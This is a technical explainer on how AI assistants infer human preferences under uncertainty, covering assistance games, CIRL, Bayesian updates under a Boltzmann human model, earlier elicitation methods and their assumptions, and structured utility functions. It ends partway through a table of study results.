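# Inferring human preferences in interactive decision-making under structured uncertainty

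## What must an assistant work out when it does not know what a person wants?

Preference inference in interactive decision-making is the problem of finding out what a person wants while already working on their behalf. It arises for household robots, coding assistants, shopping agents and any other system that shares a task with someone who has not fully specified it. The system, or *assistant*, observes the person's actions, answers and corrections, and usually has to act before this evidence is conclusive.

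The assistant has to work out which goals would explain what it has seen. It also has to decide whether to act on the most likely goal, ask, wait, or take a step that would be useful whichever goal is right. The two tasks interact, since a question is useful only if some answer to it would change what the assistant does next. The usual mathematical framework for both is the *assistance game*, which extends an older theory of decisions over time.

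### Decisions with something hidden

That older theory starts from the *Markov decision process*. It has *states*, which record everything about the world that affects what can happen next; *actions*; *transition* probabilities for the state that follows each action; and a *reward*, a number for how good the outcome is. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and the best policy has the highest expected total reward. Later rewards often count for less, in which case a reward $n$ steps away is multiplied by $\gamma^n$, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

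*Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the theory with a grocery-shopping agent. The state consists of the cart and the shop's stock. The agent can search the stock, add an item or check out, and at checkout it receives a reward that depends on how well the cart matches what the customer wanted. It sees only the results of its searches, not the whole stock, so the problem is a *partially observable* Markov decision process (POMDP). The agent therefore works with a *belief*, a probability distribution over the states it might be in. A classic result is that an agent in a POMDP needs no record of the past beyond its current belief to act optimally.

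In a plain POMDP, the agent knows the full reward function from the start, so it can be unsure whether the shop has cocoa but not whether the customer wants any.

### The assistance game

An assistance game moves the uncertainty to the reward. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, one of the computer scientists who developed the framework, described it on AXRP (2021), a podcast about AI safety research, as a decision problem with two players who share a goal and differ in what they know: the person knows the goal, and the AI system has to learn about it through interaction. Fern, Natarajan and colleagues (2014), in *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance*, formalised an early version with a finite list of goals. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the general two-player form, which often goes by the initials CIRL. In the notation of Laidlaw,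 Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, who treat house-building in Minecraft as such a game, the ingredients are:

- a set of world states $\mathcal{S}$;
- the actions open to the person, $\mathcal{A}^H$, and to the assistant, $\mathcal{A}^R$ (the letters stand for human and robot);
- a set Θ of possible *reward parameters*, one of which, θ, encodes what this person wants;
- a *prior* $p(s_1,\theta)$, the probability of each starting state and each θ before anyone has acted;
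- transition probabilities $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t)$, which depend on what both parties do;
- one shared reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$;
- a discount factor γ.

The game begins with a starting state and a θ drawn from the prior. Only the person sees θ. At each step, both the person and the assistant see the state, act, and receive the same reward. In the 2016 formulation, each also sees what the other did, and both know the prior. The order of moves differs between versions. Fern and colleagues have the two alternate, while in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, 2026) the person moves first within each step and the assistant responds. The hidden quantity can also be a state of the world rather than a preference, as in the repeated game in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues), where the person observes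 that state and the assistant must infer it from the person's actions.

In this formalism, θ can be almost anything. For a coding task, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest a set of tests that the program should pass. In an example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives the weight a person places on paperclips relative to staples. A *goal* is the special case in which the reward is 1 in states that satisfy the person and 0 in all others. Ma and colleagues use goals of this kind, where each goal is a cart that the customer would accept.

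The person's policy $\pi_H$ gives the probability of each action in a given state for someone with parameters θ. The assistant's policy $\pi_R$ cannot depend on θ, so it depends on the history of states and actions instead. The current state would not be enough, as Fern and colleagues point out, because the evidence about the goal may lie in earlier moves. A customer who picks up cocoa, reads the label and puts it back leaves the shop exactly as it was. A pair of policies earns a *joint expected return*:

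$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T}\gamma^{t-1}R(s_t,a^H_t,a^R_t;\theta)\right]$$

The expectation averages over the starting state, θ, both parties' choices and how those choices change the state. An assistant policy that maximises $J$ for a given $\pi_H$ is a *best response* to $\pi_H$.

An assistant can share a person's reward without copying the person's desires. A system that watches someone in the morning can infer that they want coffee, but, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark, the robot has no need to want coffee itself. In the game, the assistant's payoff is the person's reward, whatever that turns out to be, which is reason enough for it to learn θ. The person also has a reason to teach, for instance by showing the robot where the spare coffee is, a detour that would be pointless for someone making coffee alone.

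### From one action to a belief

Bayes' rule tells the assistant how far a single observed action should move its belief about θ:

$$P(\theta\mid s,a^H)=\frac{P(a^H\mid s,\theta)\,P(\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(a^H\mid s,\theta')\,P(\theta')}$$

The new belief in each θ is the old belief times the probability that a person with those parameters would have acted this way, rescaled so that the beliefs sum to 1. An action that is equally probable under every θ therefore leaves the beliefs unchanged. In a block-building task that Lazarski and Fisac analyse, both shapes the person might want begin with the same first block, so the robot learns nothing from seeing it placed. A θ that starts at probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence. The assistant can therefore infer only values in the *hypothesis space*, the set of values to which the prior gives some probability.

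The rule cannot run without a *human model*, an assumption about how people with given reward parameters behave. A standard choice is the Boltzmann model, in which the probability of an action rises exponentially with its value, $P(a\mid\theta)\propto\exp(\beta\,Q(a;\theta))$, or in full:

$$P(a^H\mid s,\theta)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a^H;\theta)\big)}{\sum_{a'}\exp\big(\beta\,Q(s,a';\theta)\big)}$$

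Here $Q$ is the total reward the person can expect from taking the action now and choosing well afterwards, often calculated as if the person were working alone. The parameter β sets how reliably the person picks the best option. At β = 0 every action is equally likely. As β grows, the person becomes almost certain to take a best action, choosing with equal probability among any that tie. Only differences in value matter, since an action worth $\Delta$ more than another is $e^{\beta\Delta}$ times as probable. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call such a person "noisily expert". Real people differ from this description in ways that can badly mislead the assistant.

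Suppose a customer is buying ingredients for vanilla cake, chocolate cake or bread, and the assistant initially gives each recipe a probability of one third. The customer takes cocoa from a shelf that also holds vanilla extract and yeast. For each recipe, the matching ingredient is worth 1 more than either of the others, and β is the natural logarithm of 8, about 2.08. A customer is therefore eight times as likely to take the matching ingredient as either of the others, which gives a probability of 0.8 for the matching ingredient and 0.1 for each of the others.

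| Goal | Belief before | Probability of taking cocoa | Product | Belief after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla cake | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |
| Chocolate cake | 0.333 | 0.8 | 0.267 | 0.8 |
| Bread | 0.333 | 0.1 | 0.033 | 0.1 |

The same tin of cocoa would have raised the probability of chocolate cake to almost 0.99 if β were 5, but would have left all three goals at one third if β were 0. The assistant's confidence depends as much on the β its designer assumed as on what the customer did.

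### Acting, asking and hedging

The assistant can now fetch one more item. The reward is +1 if the item suits the customer's goal, −1 if it does not, and 0 if the assistant fetches nothing. Fetching chocolate cake has an expected reward of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. If the customer answers truthfully, asking first guarantees the right item, for a reward of 1 minus a penalty for the delay and interruption. Asking is therefore better if the penalty is less than 0.4.

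That threshold moves with the belief. Before the customer touched the cocoa, the best guess was worth 1/3 − 2/3, or −1/3, so doing nothing was better than guessing, and a question was worth asking if it reduced the payoff by less than 1. If the customer makes a second choice with the same likelihoods, such as a bar of dark chocolate, the belief in chocolate cake reaches 0.97 and that threshold falls to about 0.06. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) makes the general point that uncertainty about the person's utility gives a system an incentive to seek supervision. The arithmetic also shows how this incentive can fail, because an assistant that grows confident for bad reasons stops asking too.

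An assistant can sometimes do better than guessing, without asking the person, by choosing a compromise. In the paperclip example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each, and the reward is θ per paperclip and 1 − θ per staple. The mixed batch is worth 50 whatever θ is. If the robot's average estimate of θ is one half, either specialised batch is worth only 45 in expectation. The mixed batch has the highest expected reward as long as the average estimate is between 4/9 and 5/9.

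### One hidden-state problem, or two separate ones

Once a designer settles on a fixed model of the human, $\pi_H$, the assistant no longer faces a second player who reasons about it in turn, because the human can be treated as part of the environment. Finding a best response to $\pi_H$ is then equivalent to solving a single-agent POMDP, a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah, Freire and colleagues in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020).

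The hidden state is the pair $(s,\theta)$, of which the assistant sees only $s$. After each assistant action, the environment samples the person's action from $\pi_H$, and that action is a noisy observation of $\theta$. Fern and colleagues picture the game as a stack of ordinary decision processes, one for each goal, with the assistant inside one of them and unable to see which. For the customer above, there are three copies of the shop, identical except for what the customer will reach for and what counts as success.

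CIRL also reduces to a problem with a single decision-maker, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the reduction to find the best *pair* of policies, as if the person and the assistant could agree on a plan before the person learned θ. The decision-maker is an imaginary coordinator who, at each step, gives the person a complete instruction of the form "if you want vanilla cake do this, if chocolate cake that". The number of hidden states is again the number of world states times the number of reward parameters, but there are more choices at each step. With three goals and three ingredients, the coordinator has 27 instructions to choose from, before counting the assistant's actions. Fixing the human model avoids this growth, but it prevents the person from adapting to the assistant and rules out any teaching that the designer did not write into the model.

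Neither reduction makes the problem easy. Fern and colleagues proved that even when every action has a predictable effect, deciding whether an assistant can reach a given expected reward is PSPACE-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory. They also note that the hard cases in their proof are artificial, because the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Cocoa is much stronger evidence of a person's goal than those actions are.

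A more familiar design uses one module to learn the reward function from the person and another to then optimise it. *Inverse reinforcement learning*, which infers a reward function from observed behaviour, is usually used as the first module. Rohin Shah illustrated the drawback of this split on TalkRL, a podcast about reinforcement learning, with a robot that has to bake a pie for Alice but does not know whether she wants apple, blueberry or cherry. Alice is at the office and cannot be reached, but the crust is the same for all three. An assistant that treats learning and acting as one problem can make the crust, wait for Alice to come home, ask about the filling, and finish the pie. The two-module design cannot follow this plan because it stops learning before it starts acting.

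A system with two separate modules can still keep track of its uncertainty. The first module may pass on a whole distribution, and the second may maximise expected reward under it. The difference is that the system does not count what an action would reveal as part of the action's value. With beliefs of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1, it goes for the chocolate cake and expects a reward of 0.6, even if asking a question first would have brought 0.95 after a penalty of 0.05. Re-estimating the reward after every step partly fixes this, since the system then learns from whatever it happens to see, but it still ignores what an action would reveal when choosing what to do.

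Shah described two further advantages. An assistant that knows which decisions lie ahead can ask only questions that bear on them, whereas a pure reward learner has as much reason to ask where Alice would hide from invading Martians as when she likes to have dinner. The assistant can also help in the middle of a task, fetching the mixing bowl once it sees someone gather the ingredients for a pie. If all communication must happen before any action, the assistant loses its advantage and the two approaches become equivalent. Shah's argument concerns ideal agents and, as he acknowledged, doesn't address how to compute their behaviour. It also doesn't rule out learning from human feedback, which he said can produce either kind of system.

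### Structured uncertainty

All of these calculations depend on the choice of prior. Laidlaw and colleagues draw their goals from a dataset of Minecraft houses. Shah, in *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, argues that the surroundings are evidence of people's preferences before anyone acts, because people have already arranged them to suit themselves. A vase is easy to knock over and nearly impossible to mend, so an unbroken one on a table suggests that someone has taken care of it.

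In the cake example, the prior was a list of three unrelated goals, but most wants have parts that are related. Suppose a customer can answer yes or no to whether a cake must be vegan, dairy-free and egg-free, which gives 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 combinations. A vegan cake contains neither dairy nor eggs, so three of the eight are impossible. The remaining five are the vegan cake and the four combinations of dairy and egg requirements for a cake that need not be vegan. If the customer says "vegan", only one combination is left and the assistant has nothing more to ask. An assistant that didn't know that vegan cakes exclude dairy and eggs would still have four combinations to choose between, and would ask unnecessary questions about both ingredients.

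The rule also changes which question should come first. If the five combinations are equally likely, "Should it be vegan?" gets a yes only one time in five, and a no leaves four possibilities. "Should it be dairy-free?" leaves three after a yes and two after a no, because a no also rules out vegan.

One part of a person's preference can make another more likely without logically implying it. Imagine 100 customers, of whom 30 want cake that is both dairy-free and egg-free, 10 want only dairy-free, 10 want only egg-free, and 50 want neither. Before a customer says anything, the chance that they want an egg-free cake is 40%. Once they ask for no dairy, it rises to 30 out of 40, or 75%, even though they haven't mentioned eggs.

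Both situations involve *structured uncertainty*, which is uncertainty over many possible goals whose parts are statistically or logically related, so that evidence about one part is evidence about others. Let $\theta=(\theta_1,\dots,\theta_n)$ represent a goal and its parts. If the prior is a plain product, $p(\theta)=p(\theta_1)\,p(\theta_2)\cdots p(\theta_n)$, an observation that bears only on $\theta_1$ does not change beliefs about the other parts. The uncertainty is structured when the prior does not factor in this way. A logical rule is the extreme case, in which some combinations have a probability of zero, which no later evidence can raise. If a customer says "vegan" loosely and would be delighted with butter icing, a strict rule excludes that preference whatever the customer says later.

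Laidlaw and colleagues wanted the prior for their house-building game to be "complex but structured", as they believe human preferences are in other domains. There are around $10^{400}$ possible houses, but walls tend to be the same height and roofs tend to follow a pattern. In one example, the assistant builds the walls too tall and the person breaks a single block. The assistant then removes the other blocks at that level without waiting for the person to point out each one.

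## What did earlier interactive methods assume about the person's goal?

Researchers before Laidlaw and colleagues mostly avoided sets of goals as large as the set of possible houses in Minecraft. Between 2000 and the late 2010s, they made preference inference workable by keeping θ simple. They assumed either that the person wanted one item from a known list or that a small set of numbers described what the person cared about. Designers of newer assistants still make several of the same assumptions.

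### Utilities for decision support

Some of the earliest work concerned programs that interview a person and then recommend a decision. *Making Rational Decisions using Adaptive Utility Elicitation* (Chajewska, Koller and Parr, 2000) used prenatal testing as its example. A pregnant woman could have one of two tests for chromosomal abnormalities such as Down's syndrome, or neither. Both tests raised the risk of miscarriage, but the riskier one was more accurate and available earlier in the pregnancy. The right choice depended heavily on how she felt about a miscarriage and about having a child with Down's syndrome, yet doctors at the time recommended testing to every woman over 35.

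In this method, θ was the woman's *utility function*, which gave each possible outcome a number between 0 and 1. An outcome combined five attributes: the type of test, the condition of the fetus, any loss of the pregnancy, what the woman knew about the fetus, and whether she later had a successful pregnancy. θ was therefore a list of numbers, one for each of the more than 70 outcomes that remained after excluding combinations that were impossible or never arose in practice. The prior over these lists could come from databases of other patients' utilities.

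The program learned about θ by asking *standard gamble* questions. It offered the woman a choice between some outcome for certain and a gamble that gave the best outcome with probability $p$ and the worst with probability $1-p$. The best outcome has utility 1 and the worst has utility 0, so the gamble's expected utility is $p$. If she preferred the certain outcome, its utility had to be at least $p$, and the program discarded every utility function that put it below $p$. The program stopped asking once the expected loss from following its current recommendation was small enough, which could happen long before it had determined all the utilities.

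Boutilier (2002), in *A POMDP Formulation of Preference Elicitation Problems*, kept θ as a list of utilities but allowed for wrong answers. Suppose an outcome's utility is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, the program asks whether the person prefers that outcome to a gamble with $p=0.5$, and people answer wrongly 10% of the time. If the person says yes, the probability that the utility is above 0.5 rises from 50% to 90%, but no value is ruled out. Boutilier also treated the interview as a POMDP, with the utility function as the hidden state and a cost for each question, so that the program could plan several questions ahead.

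### One goal from a list

In the hidden-goal problems of Fern and colleagues, the goal θ was a single item from a finite list, which the person picked at the start of an episode and kept until the end. One test game was a kitchen with eight recipes. Another was a grid of 49 squares in which the player had to fetch a resource, such as wood or gold, and open a door to enter each new square. After each of the player's moves, the assistant could open one door.

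Twelve computer science graduate students tried the games. In the grid, two versions of the assistant cut the number of actions by 55% and 51%. Opening doors at random would have saved 25%, and an assistant that knew the goal would have saved 78%. In the kitchen, the savings were 64% and 54%. Fern and colleagues had no group of students playing unaided, so they measured these savings against the calculated optimum for a person working alone. Real players would not always find the shortest route, so the assistants may have been more useful than the percentages indicate. However, a test of twelve students in two small games provides little evidence about other people.

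Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, applied the same idea to a robot arm that a person steers with joysticks. Here θ was the object the person wanted to pick up. Many earlier systems predicted the most likely object and helped only with that one, often in proportion to their confidence. Javdani and colleagues instead averaged the cost of each movement over the whole belief. If all the objects are in front of the arm, moving forward brings it closer to each of them, so the arm can start to help before there is any evidence of which one the person wants.

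Each object could have many acceptable grasps (16 in one example), and the system defined the cost of reaching an object as the cost of reaching its easiest grasp. This kept the list of goals short because θ represented only the object.

Ten people, all with some experience of robotics, used both this system and an older one to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup. They were significantly faster with the new system (p = 0.006) and used the joysticks less (p = 0.021). However, when asked which they preferred, on a scale from 1 (the older system) to 7 (the new one), they gave an average of 2.9, although with so few participants this was not a statistically significant preference. One of them wrote, "I still don't like feeling it has a mind of it's own".

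Some of the people who preferred the older system had resisted the arm's movements, and they would have resisted its help even if it had known which object they wanted. The list of goals covered which object to pick up but not how the person wanted to reach it. The system had a penalty for departing from a person's commands, but the penalty was the same for everyone.

### Weights on known features

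Although θ can be almost anything in a CIRL game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues used a much narrower form for their algorithm and experiments:

$$R(s;\theta)=\phi(s)^\top\theta=\theta_1\phi_1(s)+\dots+\theta_n\phi_n(s)$$

Each *feature* $\phi_i$ is a known measurement of the state, and θ contains the weight the person gives it. The experiments used a grid with either 3 or 10 features, which measured how close the robot was to certain known points. Every weight was between −1 and 1.

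The experiments used a simulated person. For each of 500 random values of θ, one version of this person demonstrated the most rewarding route, while another chose its route partly to teach the robot. The robot did better after the teaching demonstrations. In one example, the ordinary expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, so the robot learned little about the rest of the map, whereas the teacher visited both of the good areas. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues concluded that designers should expect experienced users to give teaching demonstrations, even though learning algorithms usually assume that people demonstrate the most rewarding route. The experiments did not test whether real people would teach this way.

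Demonstrations are often hard to give at all. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017), in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, point out that people struggle to demonstrate the movement of a many-jointed arm or an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and also to say how much reward it deserves. Their system showed a person two trajectories and asked which was better. Again θ was a set of weights on features that the designers had chosen. With the Boltzmann model from the previous section, the probability that someone prefers trajectory A to trajectory B is

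$$P(A\succ B\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta\,\theta^\top[\phi(A)-\phi(B)]\big)}$$

where $\phi(A)$ is the total of each feature along A. Imagine a passenger who cares about speed, with weight $w$, and about distance from other cars, with weight $1-w$. Drive A scores 3 for speed and 1 for distance, and drive B scores 2 for each. The difference in reward is $w-(1-w)=2w-1$, so a perfectly reliable passenger prefers A only if $w$ is more than one half. A single answer removes half of the possible values. Three well-chosen answers would leave one eighth of them.

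Sadigh and colleagues generated pairs of trajectories so that each answer would rule out as much of the remaining space of reward weights as possible. In a simulated driving task, this found the right reward faster than methods that did not choose or construct their questions. But each comparison yields at most one bit of information, and the number of answers needed grows with the number of weights. For this reason, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) considered comparisons alone very inefficient and combined them with demonstrations in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*.

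### The six assumptions

These methods relied on some mixture of six assumptions:

1. The designer can list the goals or reduce them to weights on known features.
2. The true goal is among the possibilities.
3. The goal stays fixed.
4. The person knows what it is.
5. Features contribute to the reward additively.
6. The person's choices are optimal apart from some noise.

All of the methods made the second, third and fourth. They differed on the others, as the table shows.

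| Work | What θ was | Additive features? | How the person chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chajewska and colleagues | A utility for each of 70 or more outcomes | Optional | Every answer is correct |
| Boutilier | A utility for each outcome | Optional | Answers are wrong at a fixed rate |
| Fern and colleagues | One goal from a list | No | Boltzmann at first, then adjusted to the user |
| Javdani and colleagues | One object from a list | No | Costlier inputs are exponentially less likely |
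| Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (experiments) | 3 or 10 weights | Yes | The robot expects noisily optimal demonstrations |
| Sadigh and colleagues | Weights on features | Yes | Noisy comparisons |

### A complete list of possibilities

Inference and planning both take little computation when the list of possible goals is short. The assistants built by Fern and colleagues and by Javdani and colleagues used Bayes' rule to update the probability of each goal, worked out what to do if that goal were certain, and averaged the results, weighted by those probabilities. This approximation ignores the value of gathering information, but it let the assistants respond to people in real time.

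Fern and colleagues also proved that a longer list of possible goals need not make an assistant much less effective. In games where unhelpful suggestions do no harm and the person always accepts a helpful one, an assistant can limit its expected loss, compared with one that knows the goal, to an amount that grows only with the logarithm of the number of goals. Each doubling therefore adds the same amount to this bound, whether from 8 recipes to 16 or from 128 to 256.

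Listing the possible goals makes sense when the setting already defines them, as with dishes in a recipe book, objects on a table or folders on a computer. But a designer can still leave some out. An existing program that suggested folders for opening and saving files considered only folders the user had visited before and the folders containing them, so any other destination had probability zero. Fern and colleagues gave some probability to all 226 folders, and the average number of clicks fell from 1.37 to 1.32 on 810 recorded requests with a simulated user. The average fell to 1.23 when the assistant also revised its suggestions each time the user ignored them.

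Completing the list helped only a little, and it was easy only because the computer already had a full list of folders. Nobody has such a list of everything a person might care about in a drive or a kitchen. Fern and colleagues called working without a known set of goals "problematic", because an assistant can observe actions but not goals and so has no obvious way to learn that a goal is missing. They thought a designer could often write a list that was useful even if incomplete. That seems right for a desktop tool, where a missing folder means an extra click or two. It is harder to accept for an assistant that acts on its best guess without giving the person an easy way to refuse.

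### A fixed goal that the person knows

If θ is fixed, every observation is evidence about the same goal, and the assistant can accumulate that evidence. In the cake example from the previous section, a customer's two chocolate-related choices raised the assistant's belief that they wanted chocolate cake to 97%. If there had been a 20% chance that the customer switched to another recipe between the two choices, with each of the others equally likely, the belief would have reached only 94%, leaving twice as much doubt. An assistant that allows for change has to keep discounting what it has already learned.

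The assumption that a person's goal stays fixed is less plausible the longer the task lasts. Boutilier writes that the utility function "never changes", which is plausible for the length of an interview. Javdani and colleagues only had to assume that a person would want the same cup until they picked it up. During a longer task, such as driving, priorities can change. A driver who usually keeps a generous following distance may care more about speed after ten minutes behind a tractor.

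The assumption that people know their own θ lets an assistant treat any question about θ as answerable, and it gives the person in a CIRL game something to teach. It is almost certainly true of someone reaching for a canteen. A standard gamble requires much more self-knowledge, since a woman may have to put a precise value on an outcome she has never experienced. Chajewska and colleagues knew that different elicitation methods give very different utilities for the same person, and that even the order in which an interviewer varies $p$ affects the result. They still wrote of an "actual indifference point" that the answers miss by some amount. Their data could fit equally well with a person having no exact utility until asked for one.

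### Additive rewards

Assuming that utility is additive greatly reduces the data needed to learn it. Chajewska and colleagues showed that 27 parameters could replace the utilities of more than 70 outcomes if the utility was a sum of smaller functions, each depending on only some of the five attributes. This assumption is weaker than giving every attribute its own weight, because attributes in the same function can still interact.

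With a weight for each feature, the computation becomes simpler too. If an assistant will learn nothing more about θ before it finishes, the value it expects from a trajectory $\tau$ is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\phi(\tau)^\top\theta\big]=\phi(\tau)^\top\,\mathbb{E}[\theta]$$

Because the reward is a weighted sum of features, the robot can replace its belief about the weights with their average and solve one ordinary decision problem. Two trajectories with the same feature totals are also equally good, regardless of the order of events, so the robot in the CIRL experiments could learn from a demonstration by matching the demonstration's feature totals.

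A weighted sum is reasonable when features trade off at a roughly constant rate, as speed and distance might over a narrow range of driving conditions. It cannot describe a cook who needs either butter or oil but not both, because if each is worth 1 alone, the sum makes the pair worth 2. The designer can add a feature for "exactly one of these", but must first recognize that it is needed. *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaced the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions. The reward could then curve or peak as a feature increased, though the designers still had to supply the features.

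### Noisily optimal choices

An assistant can help someone it has never met by assuming that the person chooses near-optimally. Fern and colleagues started with the Boltzmann model of such choices and adjusted it as they saw what each user did. They argued that the assumption suits easy but tedious tasks, such as finding a folder, because people know how to do them. In the grid game, the assistant cut the students' effort by about half even when they didn't take the shortest routes.

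The form of the noise also matters. Chajewska and colleagues observed that people make more mistakes on standard gambles when the two options are closer in value. The Boltzmann model reproduces this pattern, but their own model, which assumes no mistakes, and Boutilier's, which assumes a constant error rate, do not. The Boltzmann model also explains why a question that would be very informative if answered correctly may be a poor one to ask. *Asking Easy Questions* (2019) addresses this problem by accounting for how confidently a person can answer.

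Hadfield-Menell and colleagues varied how optimal the robot expected its teacher to be, and found that the robot's loss was lowest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing from the demonstration, while one that expected perfect behaviour could not distinguish between the many values of θ that shared the same best route.

The assumption looks weakest for robots with many joints. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, considers near-optimal demonstrations rare, which is part of the case for asking people to compare trajectories instead. Javdani and colleagues also assumed that people would steer as though nobody was helping them. This was wrong for some participants, who quickly began letting the arm do most of the moving and applied only enough input to direct it to the right object. Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018),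 in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, later solved CIRL games without requiring the person to be rational, and handled larger sets of θ than before.

### What changed with scale

The sets of possible goals were still small. Laidlaw and colleagues describe earlier assistance games as having around ten or fewer discrete reward parameters, in small two-dimensional grids, and put the number of possible goals in earlier work at less than 20. The eight recipes and the three objects on a table fit that description, but the 226 folders do not. Goals can't be counted in methods with continuous weights, but all the finite sets here are far smaller than the set of $10^{400}$ houses.

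Laidlaw and colleagues dropped both the short list of possible goals and the simple model of how people choose. Their assistant has to help build houses it did not see in training, and their best models of human players combine planning with imitation of recorded human play. Short lists are still useful for theory, as in Lazarski and Fisac's block-building task.

Other assumptions remained despite the change of scale. In the Minecraft game, the goal is still fixed for the whole episode, and the person can see it from the beginning. The reward is still additive. A correct action, meaning one that reduces the number of changes needed to finish the house, earns 1, and an incorrect action loses 1. Only the prior captures relationships between blocks, so half a roof always earns half the credit, even if the person would rather have no roof than an unfinished one. The reward also doesn't depend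 on who places the blocks. Like the people who pushed back against Javdani's robot arm, someone who wanted to build the roof themselves could not express that preference in θ.

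## What structure do human preferences have that these assumptions leave out?

The regularity of the Minecraft houses is structure in the prior, because it describes which wishes tend to occur together. The game's additive reward leaves out structure in the utility function, where the value a person places on one part of an outcome can depend on the other parts.

Preferences for two items can be positively correlated even when having one makes the other less valuable. Someone who likes one brand of cherry soda probably likes another, so the two preferences are correlated in the prior. But once there is a bottle of one in the fridge, a bottle of the other adds little. An assistant that modeled only the correlation would keep buying soda.

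Ignoring structure in the prior mostly slows learning. An assistant that treats dairy and eggs as unrelated asks a question it could have skipped, but as long as every combination has some probability, it will still find the right one after enough answers. Ignoring structure in the utility function, however, can exclude the right answer. If the hypothesis space contains only weighted sums and the person's utility is not a weighted sum, more data will only make the assistant more confident in the wrong utility.

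An additive utility cannot represent goods that are worth more together than separately. Suppose a complete bicycle is worth 1, but two wheels alone or a frame alone are worth 0. An additive utility then values the bicycle at 0 + 0 = 0. Raising the weights does not help, because any value they add to the bicycle also goes to loose wheels or a bare frame. An assistant that assumes additive utility and sees someone buy a frame and two wheels may conclude that they like wheels and order more.

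### Substitutes, complements and mixtures

In *Learning Structured Preferences*, Bergen, Evans and Tenenbaum borrowed three utility functions from economics to describe such relationships. Each applies to a bundle of $A$ units of one good and $B$ units of another, and has a parameter α between 0 and 1.

- **Substitutes:** $u(A,B)=\alpha A+(1-\alpha)B$. Either good serves the purpose alone, and α sets how well each serves it. This is the weighted sum of the earlier methods. An extra unit always adds the same amount, so the formula does not describe the full fridge either.
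- **Complements:** $u(A,B)=\min(\alpha A,(1-\alpha)B)$. The goods work only in a fixed proportion. For wheels and frames, α is 1/3. Two wheels and a frame are then worth 2/3, and so are six wheels and a frame.
- **Cobb-Douglas:** $u(A,B)=A^{\alpha}B^{1-\alpha}$. The goods work best in some ratio, but more of either still helps. If α is 1/2, a holiday with five days on the beach and five on a cruise is worth 5, and a sixth beach day raises this to about 5.5. Eight beach days and two cruise days are worth only 4.

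The Cobb-Douglas formula also gives a holiday spent entirely on the beach a value of 0, which seems too low for a holiday that Bergen and colleagues say "might get boring".

The choice of function changes what an assistant should conclude from the same evidence. In one of Bergen and colleagues' scenarios, John chose a holiday with 3 beach days and 4 cruise days over one with 4 beach days and 2 cruise days. This year he can have 5 of each, or 8 beach days and 2 cruise days, for the same price. If the goods are substitutes, his first choice implies that $3\alpha+4(1-\alpha)>4\alpha+2(1-\alpha)$, so α is below 2/3. He will take 5 of each if α is below 1/2. Under Bergen and colleagues' prior on α, which favours middle values, and assuming John never errs, the probability that he takes 5 of each is about 68%. The same calculation gives about 93% for Cobb-Douglas and 100% for complements.

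### Do people take these relationships into account?

Bergen and colleagues put questions like this to 480 people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. The researchers expected three of the 11 scenarios to fit Cobb-Douglas, four to fit substitutes and four to fit complements. Each scenario came in 16 versions with different quantities, and each participant saw five or six scenarios. Because the quantities were the same across scenarios, the researchers could see whether the relationship between the goods changed the answers. Participants in a pilot had assumed that larger bundles cost more, so the final experiment stated that the prices were equal.

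For each utility function, the researchers used Bayes' rule to infer α from the first choice, then predicted the second with the Boltzmann model, setting β to 15 because that fitted the answers well. They also tested three heuristics that did not use utilities. The best two were the Crude Ratio heuristic, which treats the ratio in the chosen bundle as ideal and picks the bundle with the closest ratio, and the Max heuristic, which picks the bundle with more of whichever good the person seems to prefer. The table shows each model's correlation with participants' judgments.

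| Scenario (intended type) | Cobb-Douglas | Substitutes | Complements | Crude Ratio | Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.79 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.89 |
| 2 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.62 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| 3 (Cobb-Douglas) | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 4 (Substitutes) | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.48 | 0.95 |
| 5 (Substitutes) | 0.69 | 0.83 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.76 |
| 6 (Substitutes) | 0.87 | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.61 | 0.93 |
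| 7 (Substitutes) | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.96 |
| 8 (Complements) | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.44 |
| 9 (Complements) | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.49 |
| 10 (Complements) | 0.78 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| 11 (Complements) | 0.46 | 0.23 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.26 |

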